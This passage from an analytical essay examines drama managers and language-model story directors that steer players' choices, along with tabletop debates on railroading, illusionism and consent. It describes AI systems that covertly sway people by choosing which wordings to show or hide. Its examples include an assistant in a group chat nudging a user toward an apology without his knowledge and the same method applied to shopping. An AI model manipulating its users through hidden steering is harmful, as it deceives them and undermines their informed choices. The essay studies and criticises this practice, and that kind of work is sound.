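Here $R_{ij}$ is player $j$'s rating of wording $i$, $W_{it}$ is how strongly that wording appeals to taste $t$, and $H_{tj}$ is how much of that taste the player has. None of these numbers can be negative. The program works out the four tastes from the ratings, and these tastes need not match the motives the wordings were written for.

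When Yu and Riedl trained the model on 80% of the players, it correctly predicted about 80% of the other players' choices. This held even when its only data on a new player were her ratings from the other book. Some of these choices were probably easy to predict, since 84% of players at the Yeti fork continued the search.

### How often players took the intended branch

Yu and Riedl then recruited another 72 people, who read five stories from *The Lost Jewels of Nabooti* with randomly chosen wordings, then one from *The Abominable Snowman* with guidance from the manager. The targets were arbitrary. The manager tried to steer 43 players to the leftmost branch at every fork and the other 29 to the rightmost.

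*Personalized Interactive Narratives via Sequential Recommendation of Plot Points* describes a smaller experiment that covered only the Yeti fork. Yu and Riedl wrote seven wordings for the fork, trained the model on 39 players and tested it on 27.

| Target | Took it without guidance | Took it with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost branch, whole story | 53.9% | 74.1% |
| Rightmost branch, whole story | 44.5% | 70.8% |
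| Yeti, single fork | 72% | 95% |
| Tigers, single fork | 28% | 66% |

All four increases are statistically significant. The one for the tigers is the most striking because the manager turned a clear minority choice into the majority choice. But in these tests the manager showed two wordings for the target and only one for each alternative, so at a fork with two branches, a player clicking at random would have chosen the target two times out of three. Some of the effect may therefore come from the target's extra wording on the list.

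A later test removed this advantage. In *Optimizing Players' Expected Enjoyment in Interactive Stories*, Yu and Riedl (2015) showed 50 players exactly one wording per branch, and the players took the target 70.8% of the time. This suggests that wording has a real effect, but the test doesn't isolate that effect because this version of the manager also favored targets it predicted players would accept.

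### Steering toward a story the player will enjoy

The 2015 paper used the same technique to steer each player toward stories she was predicted to like, rather than toward an arbitrary target. A second model predicts how much she will like each complete story. This model also learns from ratings, since players scored the story so far after every plot point.

Simply steering players toward the story with the highest predicted rating did little to raise ratings. The 28 players in that group rated their five unguided stories 3.41 on average and the guided one 3.50, which is not a significant difference.

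Yu and Riedl illustrate the problem with a story graph. One side contains four stories that the player would rate 4, and the other leads to a fork between a story she would rate 5 and one she would rate 1. A manager that chooses its target based only on the highest rating steers her toward the 5. If she is likely to take the wrong branch at the fork despite this guidance, she will probably end up with the story she would rate 1.

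Their improved manager multiplies the predicted rating $R(L)$ of each complete story $L$ by the chance $P(L)$ that the player gets there with guidance, and aims for the highest product:

$$L^* = \arg\max_L \; R(L)\,P(L)$$

Suppose guidance works 80% of the time at every fork except the last one before the 5, where it works 30% of the time. Reaching the 5 takes two forks, so it scores 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2. Each of the 4s takes three forks and scores 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 2.05, so the manager aims for one of those. Yu and Riedl call this maximising expected enjoyment, but the term is slightly loose because the formula counts only the target story and treats any other story the player might end up in as worth nothing.

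It still worked much better. Among 47 players, it raised the average rating from 3.14 for unguided stories to 3.96. Players took the target branch 81.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the simpler version. A third version, which aimed for the branch with the best average story, raised ratings from 3.27 to 3.62.

The guided story always came from a different book than the unguided ones, so novelty could have raised its rating. Novelty probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because players of the simplest version also switched books and their ratings hardly moved. Guided stories from the improved manager also scored significantly higher than those from the simplest version, but not significantly higher than those from the version that aimed for the best average.

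### The case that agency is intact

Yu and Riedl hold that their manager preserves agency because it never makes a plot point unreachable. They are right about actual agency, since a player who chooses the tigers gets them. In *Little Red Riding Hood*, by contrast, the hunter can kill the wolf, but a fairy then brings it back.

Their position also looks stronger when we consider an unguided story, where somebody still has to word the options and no wording is neutral. Players can't see where a branch leads, so they choose whatever sounds interesting or safe, and this can take them into a story they won't enjoy. A manager that can forecast their enjoyment uses the same superficial cues to steer them toward a better story. Players can still ignore the manager, and with the best version they did so about a fifth of the time.

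Most guided players didn't report feeling controlled. Yu (2015), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Personalized Drama Management*, gave 15 yes-or-no questions to 68 players, split between a guided story, an unguided one, and one in which the manager made every choice for them. Only 14% of guided players felt the system had tried to push them toward a particular ending, compared with 30% of unguided players and 82% of those without choices. All the guided players felt their choices had affected later events. However, 48% of them sometimes felt they had too little control over the story's direction, compared with 35% of unguided players. The guided and unguided groups did not differ significantly on any question, but with 23 people recruited for each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

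### The case that the player has lost something

Yu concludes that the manager can guide players "without being noticed", and considers this a strength. But players who don't notice the steering will say they were in control whether or not it reduced their agency, so the questionnaire is poor evidence that they lost none. The papers also shift between two standards. The 2013 paper says that showing at least one option per branch ensures "true player agency", then argues in its discussion that "the appearance of player agency" will remain.

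Reachability is also a very weak guarantee, as it was for Ben when a strong enough hint made his apology nearly certain. Yu fitted a formula for the chance that a player takes the target at a fork with two branches:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.086 + 1.151a - 1.092b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the predicted rating of the best wording for the target and $b$ that of the worst wording for the alternative. Suppose each branch has one wording that the player would rate 4 and another that she would rate 2. The formula gives a 92% chance that she takes whichever branch the manager is aiming for, so the same branch can have a 92% or an 8% chance depending on the manager's choice of target, which she never sees. Real players were less predictable than the formula implies, but a more accurate model would bring their choices closer to these odds, and they would still have complete agency by Yu and Riedl's criterion.

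The player also doesn't get to read every wording. Yu says that the extra wordings contain no new information and differ only in motive, but some of them do seem to add information. One choice is whether to look for the Yeti below the base camp or above it. In one wording, the reason to go to the canyon is that most earlier sightings were there. In a wording for the opposite branch, the earlier reports are "outdated and probably misleading". These are claims about the evidence, and the manager can show the player one and hide the other according to which way it is steering.

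Suppose Ben, in the flatmates' game, can click either "Apologise to Ana, who misses you" or "Spend an evening with a mediator". The manager has held back another line for the mediator option, "A mediator could help you two plan around your night shifts", because the model predicted that he would find it convincing. Ben can still choose the mediator, but he has lost the best reason for doing so. A program that picked wordings at random might hide the same line, but it wouldn't be more likely to hide the lines that suited him best.

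I find this objection stronger than the defence, although it isn't really about agency in the narrow sense. Ben's click still decides what happens, but the manager interferes with how he chooses what to click, and keeping every option open doesn't prevent that. This interference may or may not be manipulation in the philosophers' sense. Yu and Riedl use the word freely, describing in their 2014 paper a manager that can "manipulate players into making optimal narrative choices without reducing player agency".

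The better defence of the 2015 manager is that it works toward stories the player will like, though that benefit comes entirely from how it picks the target. The part that sways the player works for any target, as the arbitrary left and right branches showed. Yu discusses restricting the targets to stories the author prefers, and accepts that ratings could then fall for players whose tastes differ greatly from the author's. He also suggests using the algorithm in online shopping to influence a customer's choices "if we have a selected product for the customer", which would still leave the customer free to buy anything in the shop.

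Players in these experiments didn't know that a program had picked the wording to influence their choices. Telling half of them beforehand would have shown whether the steering still worked on players who knew about it, and whether they minded.

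## When do players accept guidance, and when do they call it railroading?

Players of tabletop role-playing games accept a lot of guidance from the game master. They mostly object when the game master cancels a player's chosen action because it doesn't fit the planned story, which they call railroading. They disagree about whether guidance is acceptable if they never find out about it. Most of this argument takes place on blogs and forums, among people who run games. It is good evidence of what players object to, but it doesn't reliably show how many players object.

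### Limited, failed and cancelled choices

*The Railroading Manifesto* (2015), by Justin Alexander of the blog *The Alexandrian*, defines railroading narrowly, as when the game master "negates a player's choice in order to enforce a preconceived outcome". Both conditions must hold. Secretly raising an ogre's armour score so that a player's sword blow misses is railroading, while a miss caused by a low roll is an ordinary failure. A fixed future event isn't railroading as long as it doesn't negate a player's choice. For example, in a campaign about FBI agents in 1945, the game master knows from the start that the newspapers will soon report Hitler's death.

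Suppose the flatmates' quarrel is a tabletop game, the game master wants an apology, and Ben's player would rather find a mediator. If the town has never had a mediator, the game master has limited the player's options. If Ben phones a mediator and the player fails the roll to persuade her, the attempt fails under the rules. But if the game master decides while Ben is dialling that the mediator has just left the country, so that Ben will have to talk to Ana himself, the game master has cancelled the player's choice.

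Ben's player may not be able to tell these cases apart. Alexander describes players who try to teleport past some frost giants when the game master wants them to meet the giants' king, so the game master adds a magical field that blocks teleporting. If the field had been in the game master's notes for a week, the spell would have failed in the same way, but the players would have had much less to complain about because what matters is when and why the game master added the field.

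By this definition, some of the drama managers' repairs, such as jamming the bank guard's gun or reviving the wolf, are railroading. Removing the safe from *Anchorhead* before the player has looked for it is harder to classify, because she hasn't yet made a choice for the program to cancel.

Alexander thinks techniques for limiting choice need their own name. Celebrim, a poster on the role-playing forum EN World, calls all of them railroading and argues that virtually every game needs a little of it. Alexander's usage better identifies what players resent, but it lets a game master avoid the label by removing options early enough.

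A planned sequence of events doesn't have to override the players' choices. Alexander describes a mystery in which the players find their house burgled, trace the burglar, and then recover the stolen relic from the mob boss who hired him. The order is fixed, but a game master could run the mystery many times without forcing anyone, because the players can identify the burglar from fingerprints, a neighbour's camera, gossip or a spell, and they can fight the boss, rob him or do him a favour.

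The pressure to railroad grows as the required outcome becomes more specific and less likely. It is easy to arrange for players to meet an ogre, harder to make them fight it, and harder still to make them kill it with one particular spear. Alexander's example of bad design is a published adventure in which the players learn who the villain is and will almost certainly confront her. The author needs them to follow her home instead, so the adventure puts one contrived obstacle after another in their way.

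### Force, illusionism and participationism

Many of the terms for hidden guidance, including "force", come from the Forge, a website and forum for independent role-playing games. In May 2004, the Forge published the first draft of a glossary by its moderator, Ron Edwards. A poster in the EN World discussion *Judgement calls vs "railroading"* defines force as taking away a player's control over their character's significant decisions, or over the outcomes of those decisions, including by overriding the game's normal procedures.

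Posters in another EN World discussion, *"Illusionism" and "GM force" in RPGing*, disagree about how force relates to railroading. One treats force as a single act and railroading as the result of enough such acts. Another objects that a single session can be a railroad. A third points out that a game master can use force without steering toward a planned ending, for example by secretly changing a dice roll to save a character from a silly death.

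Illusionism is railroading that players don't notice, so they believe their choices mattered. RPG Theory Review's *Lesson* (2007) describes it as a way to "offer the appearance of choice without its substance", and notes that players of a skilled illusionist have probably never realised it. An unseen change to the world isn't illusionism if it takes no decision away from the players, because it then doesn't meet the definition of force. A poster in one discussion, *RPGs are ... Role Playing Games*, suggests that a game master who secretly adds a monster because a player happened to mention it is already practising illusionism. That goes too far, since adding the monster needn't take a decision away from anyone.

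Game masters once learned illusionism from rulebooks. The poster who opened the discussion of force quotes *The Traveller Book* (1982), which recommends guiding players gently to the right places and adds that, properly done, "the players never know that the referee has manipulated them". The game's 1977 edition has no such passage. Another poster replies that 1970s rulebooks said little about the game master's job, and that railroading became one of several tools when the job grew to include making a good story. *Call of Cthulhu* (1981) instead told game masters to keep firm control but always change their plans to accommodate the players.

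Edwards thought that games often described the game master's job in a contradictory way, with the game master as the author of the story and the players deciding what its protagonists do. He called this "The Great Impossible Thing to Believe Before Breakfast" (quoted in Bernstein, 2004, *Game. Narrative. Simulation*). The same conflict arises for drama managers when a player acting as Hamlet kills Claudius in the first act. Under illusionism, the game master hides the conflict by controlling the story while letting the players believe that they decide what the protagonists do.

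In participationism, the players know that the game master controls the plot, and they accept this, perhaps because they want to see a good story and enjoy playing their characters within it. They may still not want to know when the game master is intervening. A group can ask its game master to keep them on the main plot and to hide the interventions. The game master can therefore be open about the practice while keeping particular acts secret. Someone who has read the *Traveller* passage knows that referees do this, but hasn't necessarily agreed to it.

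### The ogre on every road

The standard test case is the quantum ogre, a monster that the game master places wherever the players choose to go. It seems to have originated in Dreams in the Lich House's *shell game in sandbox* (2011). The players must search three woods for an object. One game master decides beforehand what each wood contains. Another prepares a detailed encounter with an ogre, puts it in whichever wood the players enter first, and puts the object in one of the others.

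Librarians and Leviathans' *Looking for Ogre* (2013) points out that critics soon exaggerated the example. The original game master wanted the players to have a chance to meet the ogre. In later retellings, the players had to meet it, then fight it, and finally fight it in the approved way. The inventor of the example eventually turned against it too, deciding that "any kind of illusionism is a bad practice".

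Librarians and Leviathans also lists ten ways to place an ogre, an artefact and nothing in three woods. Four are enough to show what the game master's choice changes. The odds in this table are for players who choose woods blindly and keep going until they have the artefact.

| How the game master places the contents | Ogre comes before artefact | Artefact is in the first wood | Can scouting help? |
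|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns them to particular woods before play | 1/2 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Puts nothing in the first wood explored, the ogre in the second and the artefact in the third | Always | Never | No |
| Shuffles three cards and lays one face down on each wood | 1/2 | 1/3 | Only if the game master looks |
| Shuffles three cards and draws one at each wood explored | 1/2 | 1/3 | No |

Players who choose where to go without any information face the same odds under the first and last methods, and they could never tell from play which one the game master was using. The methods differ once the players look for tracks or question a woodcutter. If the ogre lives in a particular wood, they can find this out and go around it, but if the next card will be the ogre wherever they go, nothing they learn about the woods can help them.

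A quantum ogre also tends to turn into railroading when players scout ahead. Librarians and Leviathans quotes a critic called Cat, who says that a game master with a favourite encounter becomes evasive when players investigate. The players find no tracks, their mind-reading fails, and anti-magic fields appear when they try to teleport. Librarians and Leviathans correctly replies that a game master can move an ogre around without doing any of this, but one who has privately committed to the ogre encounter has a reason to use these tactics.

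Whether players accept guidance depends largely on what they thought they were choosing. If they picked one of three woods that seemed identical, the game master can put an ogre there without frustrating any preference. But if they had heard about an ogre in the second wood and went to the third to avoid it, moving the ogre to the third cancels their choice. Similarly, in the flatmates' game, the game master might have Ben run into Ana whether he goes to the kitchen or out for a walk. This overrules Ben if he went out to avoid her, but not if he went out for milk.

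*Quantum Ogres & You* (2026) argues against quantum ogres but accepts an ogre from a random-encounter table, even one rolled before the players pick a passage, because the game master didn't choose it. That answers the charge of railroading, since nobody had an outcome in mind, but it doesn't give the players any more say. *Librarians and Leviathans* suggests that randomness undermines agency, because a game master who doesn't know what is coming can't plant clues about it. Nelson and Mateas made much the same argument against drama managers that pick an ending at random.

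One compromise, which Mike Shea (2026) recommends in *Quantum Ogres and the Eight Steps*, is to prepare secrets, places, characters, monsters and treasure separately, then build an encounter from them in response to what the characters have done. A secret can then turn up wherever the players look for it. The game master still controls a lot, but the scene depends on the players' choice instead of happening whichever path they take.

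### Players who steer themselves

In live role-play, or larp, where participants physically act out their characters, "steering" has a different meaning. Markus Montola, Jaakko Stenros and Eleanor Saitta use the word for players directing their own characters for reasons outside the fiction. For example, a player whose character would storm out might keep her in the room because the scene needs her, or because dinner is about to arrive.

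A player who steers in this sense knows that she is doing it and why, and she can stop. Her character has no separate wishes for her to override. Neither point excuses a game master who arranges for her character to stay. The distinction is less clear in a group. If Ben's player has Ben apologise because it is late and everyone wants to go home, he has steered only his own character, but Ana's player now has to respond to an apology when she may have been looking forward to a fight.

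Larp organisers also steer in the drama manager's sense. *Combat Narratology* (Brind, 2023) studies the moment when players do something unexpected and the writer's plan no longer fits. It separates the plot, meaning the planned events, from the story that emerges in play, and offers organisers a four-step process for predicting during play where that story is heading. Organisers can use the prediction to follow the players by adapting the plan, but it could also help them stop the story from going where the players are taking it.

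### What players said about drama managers

Few drama managers have been tested with human players who could say what they thought of the interventions. Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues, in *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, had 22 people play a rebuilt part of *Anchorhead* twice, once with a drama manager and once without. Half played with the manager first. Nobody learned which game had the manager until they had finished both, which took about 45 minutes on average. Nine players had little or no gaming experience.

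The manager could take 28 actions, including doing nothing. It looked ahead as Weyhrauch's did, but it scored a possible future partly by how interesting this player would find it:

$$s = c\,p + (1 - c)\,a$$

Here $p$ is the predicted interest, $a$ is the score from the author's rules, and $c$ is the program's confidence in its prediction. The program based that prediction on feedback from earlier players with similar habits. If it had little information about a player, it relied on the author's rules.

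Inexperienced players were grateful for the help. One wandered around town for so long in the unmanaged game that he asked if he could quit. Another played with the manager first and assumed its hints were part of the game. He realized how they had helped him only when he played without them, and he didn't seem to mind. Experienced players were less impressed. One found the hints "too obvious" and suggested that the game offer a hint as an extra action, so players could decide whether they wanted it.

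One player, P21, felt manipulated by the manager, which predicted that he would dislike one of the endings and blocked the action that led to it. He noticed because he knew about that action from an earlier game. He said he would have preferred a hint toward the other ending, and that he would play such games again "if there are no deniers". The paper says that this was his second game, but its schedule has him playing with the manager in his first, so one of these details must be wrong.

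Sharma and colleagues conclude that the manager improved the experience, especially for beginners. The interviews support the claim about beginners, but the study is weak evidence for anything more detailed. One of the designers watched each session, told the players which game had the manager and what it had done, and then interviewed them. The interview also covered both games at once, so players' answers about whether they felt able to influence the outcome can't show whether the manager changed that feeling.

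Another player's experience suggests that help can make play less interesting even when nobody resents it. Hints led him to a puzzle that a similar player had enjoyed solving alone, and he found the puzzle less interesting because of them. Sharma and colleagues also compared players' interest with several features of how they had played. Only the record of what the manager had done to them had an appreciable correlation with interest, and it was modest (0.26).

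*Anchorhead* is all text, but Sullivan, Chen and Mateas, in *Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game*, tried the same kind of manager in EMPath, a graphical game they built, set in a dungeon of 25 rooms. The player needs a candle and a magic talisman to escape. The manager can drop a note about these items in the next room, and the player is free to leave it there. It can also remove a note before she finds it. The paper reports that preliminary tests showed a positive effect on players' experience, but it gives no figures. The manager also tries to keep plot points from coming too close together or too far apart, which would have helped the man who wanted to quit.

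Bates and his colleagues ran a bus-station experiment with live actors, who received orders from a director through headphones. The headphones worked only one way, so the actors couldn't tell the director when a participant was unhappy with where things were going.

### Does it matter if nobody finds out?

Some game masters consider a convincing illusion of choice good craft. They argue that players come to have fun, and that agency is one source of fun among others. In *Quantum Ogres*, Sivaranjan (2013) thinks it pointless to offer a fork in the road if both branches are the same, but he isn't sure it matters whether an ogre battle was predetermined "if it was awesome."

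Librarians and Leviathans defends the illusion of choice from the player's point of view. A player who chooses a wood blindly and finds it empty has gained nothing except an hour of searching. The game master is usually a friend who has put work into the ogre, and the player would like to meet it. A game master who waits to decide where things are can also spare a badly wounded party another fight. On this view, players want to control how they deal with what they meet, and they don't much care whether the game master would have moved it if they had gone another way.

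The other side holds that players who were deceived have been wronged, however much they enjoyed themselves. Posters in the EN World discussion *What is player agency to you?* disagree about a thought experiment. A skilled game master uses a quantum ogre, and the player has a great time, believing his decision led him to it. Later, a clumsy game master gives him the same choice but tells him that left and right both lead to the ogre, and he is angry. The poster who proposed the example says the player "rightfully" believed in the first choice, while another asks how anyone can rightfully believe something false.

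The example shows that the feeling of agency alone can explain the player's enjoyment. Yu's guided readers, who seldom felt pushed toward an ending, are in the same position. But the complaint is that the player thought he was deciding something when he wasn't, and this is still true if enjoyment scores are higher.

The game master's secrecy is also evidence that players care whether a battle was fixed, because telling them wouldn't spoil it if they didn't. Defenders of illusionism can answer that explaining a magic trick would spoil it too, and the audience isn't wronged by the secret. But people at a magic show know they will be tricked, while a player at an illusionist's table may have been told that the dice decide what happens.

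RPGnet's *Railroading* warns that discovering the deception can make players think less of games they had already enjoyed, which weakens the pleasure that was supposed to justify it. Alexander thinks railroading also harms later games, because players who have lost enough choices stop making them and look for the path the game master has planned. He once ran a conspiracy game in which several factions wanted to use the players' characters. The players spent the whole time trying to work out which character they were supposed to follow, because their last game master had led them around that way.

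Players sometimes think they are being railroaded when they are not. An account on RPGnet describes a player who thought a job was stupid and dangerous but assumed the group had to take it because the game master had drawn a map. For several sessions he had wanted to do something else but had never said so. When he finally proposed his own plan, which involved a hired biker gang and a truck with a ramp for jumping cars over a fence, the game improved.

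The defenders have a stronger case when players choose blindly and nothing depends on the choice. Once players have scouted, saved a spell to help them choose, or argued for an hour about which road is safer, they have relied on the game master's honesty, and the fun they had doesn't justify misleading them.

### What players agree to beforehand

Groups can settle much of what counts as railroading by agreement before the game starts. RPGnet argues that players who agree to a published adventure shouldn't then complain about being railroaded, since these adventures often have a linear plot. It also recommends that groups discuss their expectations beforehand.

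The conversation is much better evidence of consent. A player who agrees to the burglary mystery has accepted that there will be a burglary and a mob boss, but he hasn't obviously accepted that the game master may change his dice rolls. Even when a player asks for railroading, Alexander argues, the game master learns almost nothing about what he wants, because the word means being forced to do what you don't want to do. The player might want a clear goal, a story with a strong plot, or just fewer decisions, and the game master has to ask which. Alexander also suggests ending each session by asking the players what they plan to do in the next one, so that the game master can prepare the road they will take and doesn't have to move the ogre onto it.

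Consent also depends on whether players could join another game. Players who post stories about nightmare game masters often say they put up with behaviour they hated because they were desperate to play and thought they had few other chances. Their staying is weak evidence that they accepted how the game master ran the game, because a bad game seemed better to them than none.

Many groups now use safety tools, such as a card marked with an X that any player can point to when a scene becomes uncomfortable. These tools work well for visible content, such as torture or a spider, but they help little against hidden steering, because a player can't object to something she hasn't noticed.

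Whether players accept guidance seems to depend most on whether they know the game master controls the plot. Players who know this can accept choices that have very little effect on the story, and their agreement means something if they are able to leave. Players who don't know need their choices to affect the story, at least the ones they made for a reason. In either case, hints that players can ignore cause little trouble. Players typically complain when the game master invites a choice and then secretly cancels it.

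Players may, however, sensibly prefer not to know about a particular nudge when it happens. The person playing Ben could agree that the game master will nudge the story toward a reconciliation without saying when, and will never undo anything Ben does. He would then have to trust the game master to keep the second promise. According to DMDavid's *Illusionism*, *Chivalry & Sorcery* (1978) advised game masters to write down a dungeon's details in advance, so that they could "prove them on paper" if players doubted their honesty. Ben's player could likewise ask to see the game master's notes after the game. The real Ben, in a group chat with an assistant, wouldn't think to ask for such a record because he doesn't know the assistant is steering him toward an apology.

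## How do language models direct stories with human players in them?

A language model can respond to anything a player types, so an author no longer has to write a continuation for every choice. Most systems that direct a story with a language model still work from an explicit list of events, as the classic drama managers did. They usually handle interventions through a prompt, and they rarely have a player model or a formula for scoring the finished story. The lack of a formula matters to players because authors could use it to set how much players' choices should count.

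### A director that rewrites its plan

Han, Chen and colleagues built an early system of this kind on GPT-3.5 and described it in *IBSEN* (2024). One language agent is the director, others are actors, and a person can join as a character. The author supplies an ordered list of plot objectives. For each objective, the system repeats these steps:

1. The director writes an outline that leads from the story so far to the objective.
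2. It turns the outline into a script for the next few turns, with a speaker and a draft line for each.
3. It gives the next actor the outline, a summary of the draft line and some keywords, and the actor writes the real line. (Actors who received the full draft tended to copy it.)
4. It asks the language model whether the dialogue has now achieved the objective, and moves to the next one if so.

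The player gets no instructions. If the player does something that doesn't complete the objective, the director keeps the objective but replaces the outline and script with new ones that take the action into account. If the objective were for Ben to apologize and his player asked for a mediator, the director could write a scene about mediators, but the scene would still have to lead to the apology.

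In *Anchorhead*, the game signalled to the manager that the player had found the safe. In IBSEN, the language model judges whether a plot objective is complete. Human judges agreed with 82% of its verdicts that an objective was complete, and it recognised 72% of the completions they identified. IBSEN also counts an objective as complete if it is still incomplete after nine turns, which happened 11 times in ten plays of 14 objectives each.

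Han and colleagues tried the system with a human player by taking the role themselves. In five plays adapted from Ibsen's *Hedda Gabler*, they played a journalist at a press conference about a man's suicide. In one exchange, the journalist tells a colleague that Hedda gave the dead man his pistol, and another reporter later asks her about it in public. In another, he shouts at Hedda's group to wait as they leave for the conference, but an assistant apologises and they go in. The player could therefore change the subject of the conference but could not prevent it. When the journalist acted often, the director was less likely to reach its objective in time, so a persistent player could at least delay the plot until it moved on at the nine-turn limit.

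### Scenes and adjustable plots

The toolkit Open-Theatre (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a story into scenes. Each scene has a setting, a motivation for every character and a list of plotlines, and the next scene starts when those plotlines are complete. In a detective story set in a railway station during a typhoon, the script has a woman called Masako hand out towels. If the player asks why she seems nervous, she can answer, but the script still requires her to hand out the towels.

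The author can have one agent play all the characters or have a director instruct a separate agent for each. Without the toolkit's memory system, the single agent kept to the plot better (4.3 out of 5, against 3.7), while separate agents played their characters more consistently (4.6 against 3.5). GPT-4o assigned these scores to games played by AI players.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama*, used the same detective story but let the list of plots change during play. The list, or plot chain, marks each plot as complete or incomplete. At regular intervals, a reflection step revises it in light of what the player seems to want:

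$$p_t^* = \text{Reflection}(x_t, p_t, m_t, o_t, \sigma)$$

Here $p_t$ is the current chain, $x_t$ the player's input, $m_t$ the memories, $o_t$ the observations and $\sigma$ the script. The characters then act on the revised chain $p_t^*$. Each reflection can only change one incomplete plot or add one new plot, because the model tended to rewrite too much without this limit.

In one example, the player asks whether someone in the room frightens Masako, and the system adds a plot in which she cryptically passes on a secret message. This gives the player some power over the plot points, which IBSEN's fixed objectives don't allow. Changing the plot this way also causes new errors. A question about tennis led the system to add a tennis court that the story world didn't contain, and an offer to help Masako led it to reveal a key event from the next scene too early.

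### Rules in plain language

*An Authoring Framework for LLM-Based Drama Managers* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes Dramamancer, which uses storylets instead of a fixed sequence. A story's author writes each storylet as a condition and an instruction, both in ordinary language. When the model judges that a condition has just come true, the system adds the instruction to the model's prompt. A storylet can also have direct effects, such as bringing in a character or changing the scene.

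In the flatmates' game, the condition might be that Ben admits he was loud, and the instruction might be for Ana to soften. The author could also add a fallback storylet, in which Ana knocks on Ben's door if nothing else has triggered for a set number of turns. Fallbacks help the kind of player who wandered around *Anchorhead* without triggering anything.

The stated aim is to keep the story "on the rails" for the author without overly restricting "the player's perceived freedom of action". Like the goal Riedl and colleagues set for drama managers, this aim protects the player's perceived agency but not necessarily their actual agency.

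An overlapping team built Elsewise, a tool that shows authors where players are likely to take a story. In *ELSEWISE*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that improvised responses to free text weaken plot progression. For example, a player who is meant to rescue a kidnapped princess might find the villain early and defeat him before the kidnapping. The player has acted freely, but now has nobody to rescue and can't reach the rest of the author's story.

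The worked example is a children's story about a duckling who stands up to a bullying goose. In simulated games, some ducklings find another pond and live there happily, so the author adds a rule that a duckling who tries to leave will realise it has to stay. Another rule says that when the goose attacks, the duckling's mother gets hurt and the duckling becomes angry and thinks about confronting the goose.

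These rules change what the player's character thinks and feels, which the player would normally decide, whereas a jammed gun or a locked door changes the world around the character. The rule about the pond is also railroading by Alexander's definition. It takes one sentence to write, and a ten-year-old player may mistake its effect for the duckling's own idea.

### Facts that code can check

A hybrid system from 2026 puts more of the story under the control of ordinary code. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, represent the world as a set of facts $w$. Every event or action $\eta$ has preconditions, a set of facts it adds and a set it deletes:

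$$\text{Result}(w, \eta) = (w \setminus \text{Del}_\eta) \cup \text{Add}_\eta$$

A language model matches the player's typed command to an existing action or writes a new one. The code then applies the action only if all its preconditions are among the current facts. For example, the code stops a dead wolf from eating anyone, but only if the model listed being alive as a precondition. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a game called IF:CARGO that divides the work similarly. Players write rules in ordinary language, a model translates them into a restricted set of commands, and the game engine checks the commands before running them.

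Clerc and colleagues compared three managers on *Little Red Riding Hood*, again with the player as the hunter. The open manager carries out the player's command if it can, and sometimes triggers a random event instead. The repair manager does the same until no event or action is possible, for example because the hunter killed the wolf too soon. It then has the language model propose new events and searches for a sequence that leads to the ending. The third manager lets the other characters act for themselves after each turn by the player. GPT-5 mini played the hunter in 100 games with each manager.

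| Manager | Player agency | Manager's control | Author's intent | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Repair | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Independent characters | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The repair manager raised the share of games that reached the ending from 52% to 80%, but it had the lowest agency score. Independent characters gave the player the most agency but preserved almost none of the author's story.

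"Player agency" here means the share of the player's commands that the manager carried out unchanged. This comes closer to measuring actual agency than a questionnaire does, but Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how the player feels or what effect a command really has on the world. Ben would get a perfect score if he could buy milk whenever he liked, even if nothing he did affected the quarrel.

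### Where the old parts went

The table compares these designs with the four things an author had to give a search-based drama manager.

| System | Plot points | Interventions | Player model | Author's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSEN | Explicit list; a prompt judges completion | Prompts write outlines and instructions; code enforces the nine-turn limit | Only the lines the director drafts for the player | The ordered list |
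| Open-Theatre | Explicit list for each scene | Prompts guide the characters; completed plotlines change the scene | None | The script |
| Wu and colleagues' system | Explicit list that a prompt can revise | Prompts guide the characters | A prompt interprets the player's intentions | The script, as revised |
| Dramamancer | Plain-language conditions that the model judges | Authors write instructions and effects; the model improvises the rest | None | Implicit in the storylets |
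| Clerc and colleagues' system | Facts that code checks | Explicit events, some written by the model during play | None | A set of facts that must become true |

Language models that direct stories mostly lack an evaluation function. The closest thing to one is the repair manager's search, which only records whether a continuation can reach the ending. Nelson and Mateas could make their manager intervene less by raising the weight on the player's choices. An author who tells a language model to respect the player's choices has no such weight to adjust and must run many games to find out what the instruction does.

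### Directing through what characters know

Concordia's game master can be set up to direct in another way. Vezhnevets and colleagues divide Concordia's users into those who evaluate AI systems, those who simulate societies, and "dramatists", who want a good story. They adapted these categories from Ron Edwards's classification of role-players.

A dramatist can make the game master a narrative director that assigns the roles of protagonist and antagonist and controls what each of them knows. For example, only the antagonist might know about events planned for the third act, which raises the tension. In the flatmates' game, the director could tell Ana that Ben is viewing a room tomorrow but not tell Ben that she already regrets the quarrel. Neither of them loses an option, and nobody has to say anything persuasive. This is ordinary plotting if programs play both characters, but a person playing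 Ben would make his decision using facts that the director picked for dramatic effect.

The dramatist's game master can also decide the results of actions by what makes a satisfying story, even if this makes the story somewhat less consistent. Ana might fail to hear Ben's knock because it is too early in the plot for them to make up. Vezhnevets and colleagues present these as ways to configure the library and didn't test them on players.

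### Choosing words by their predicted effect

Designers of classic drama managers had to guess how strongly a hint would influence the player. *I Cast Detect Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2022) trained a game master model to predict this effect and choose its words accordingly. The training data came from about 47,000 dialogues on a web forum where people play Dungeons & Dragons. The game suits this purpose because players often announce an "ability check", a dice roll that shows what they are attempting. For example, a player who searches the bushes makes a perception check.

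The training had four stages:

1. People labelled about 2,500 game master posts, marking the sentence, if any, that guided the player. A model trained on these labels then worked backwards from players' checks to find the guiding sentences in another 41,000 dialogues.
2. GPT-3 read each exchange, including what the player did next, and wrote down what the game master had probably intended.
3. A player model learned to predict the next check from the conversation and the game master's words. It was right about 71% of the time, compared with 76% for people.
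4. The game master model practised writing guidance for a given intention, and received a reward when the player model predicted the intended check.

The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{A}(C, T) = A(I) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

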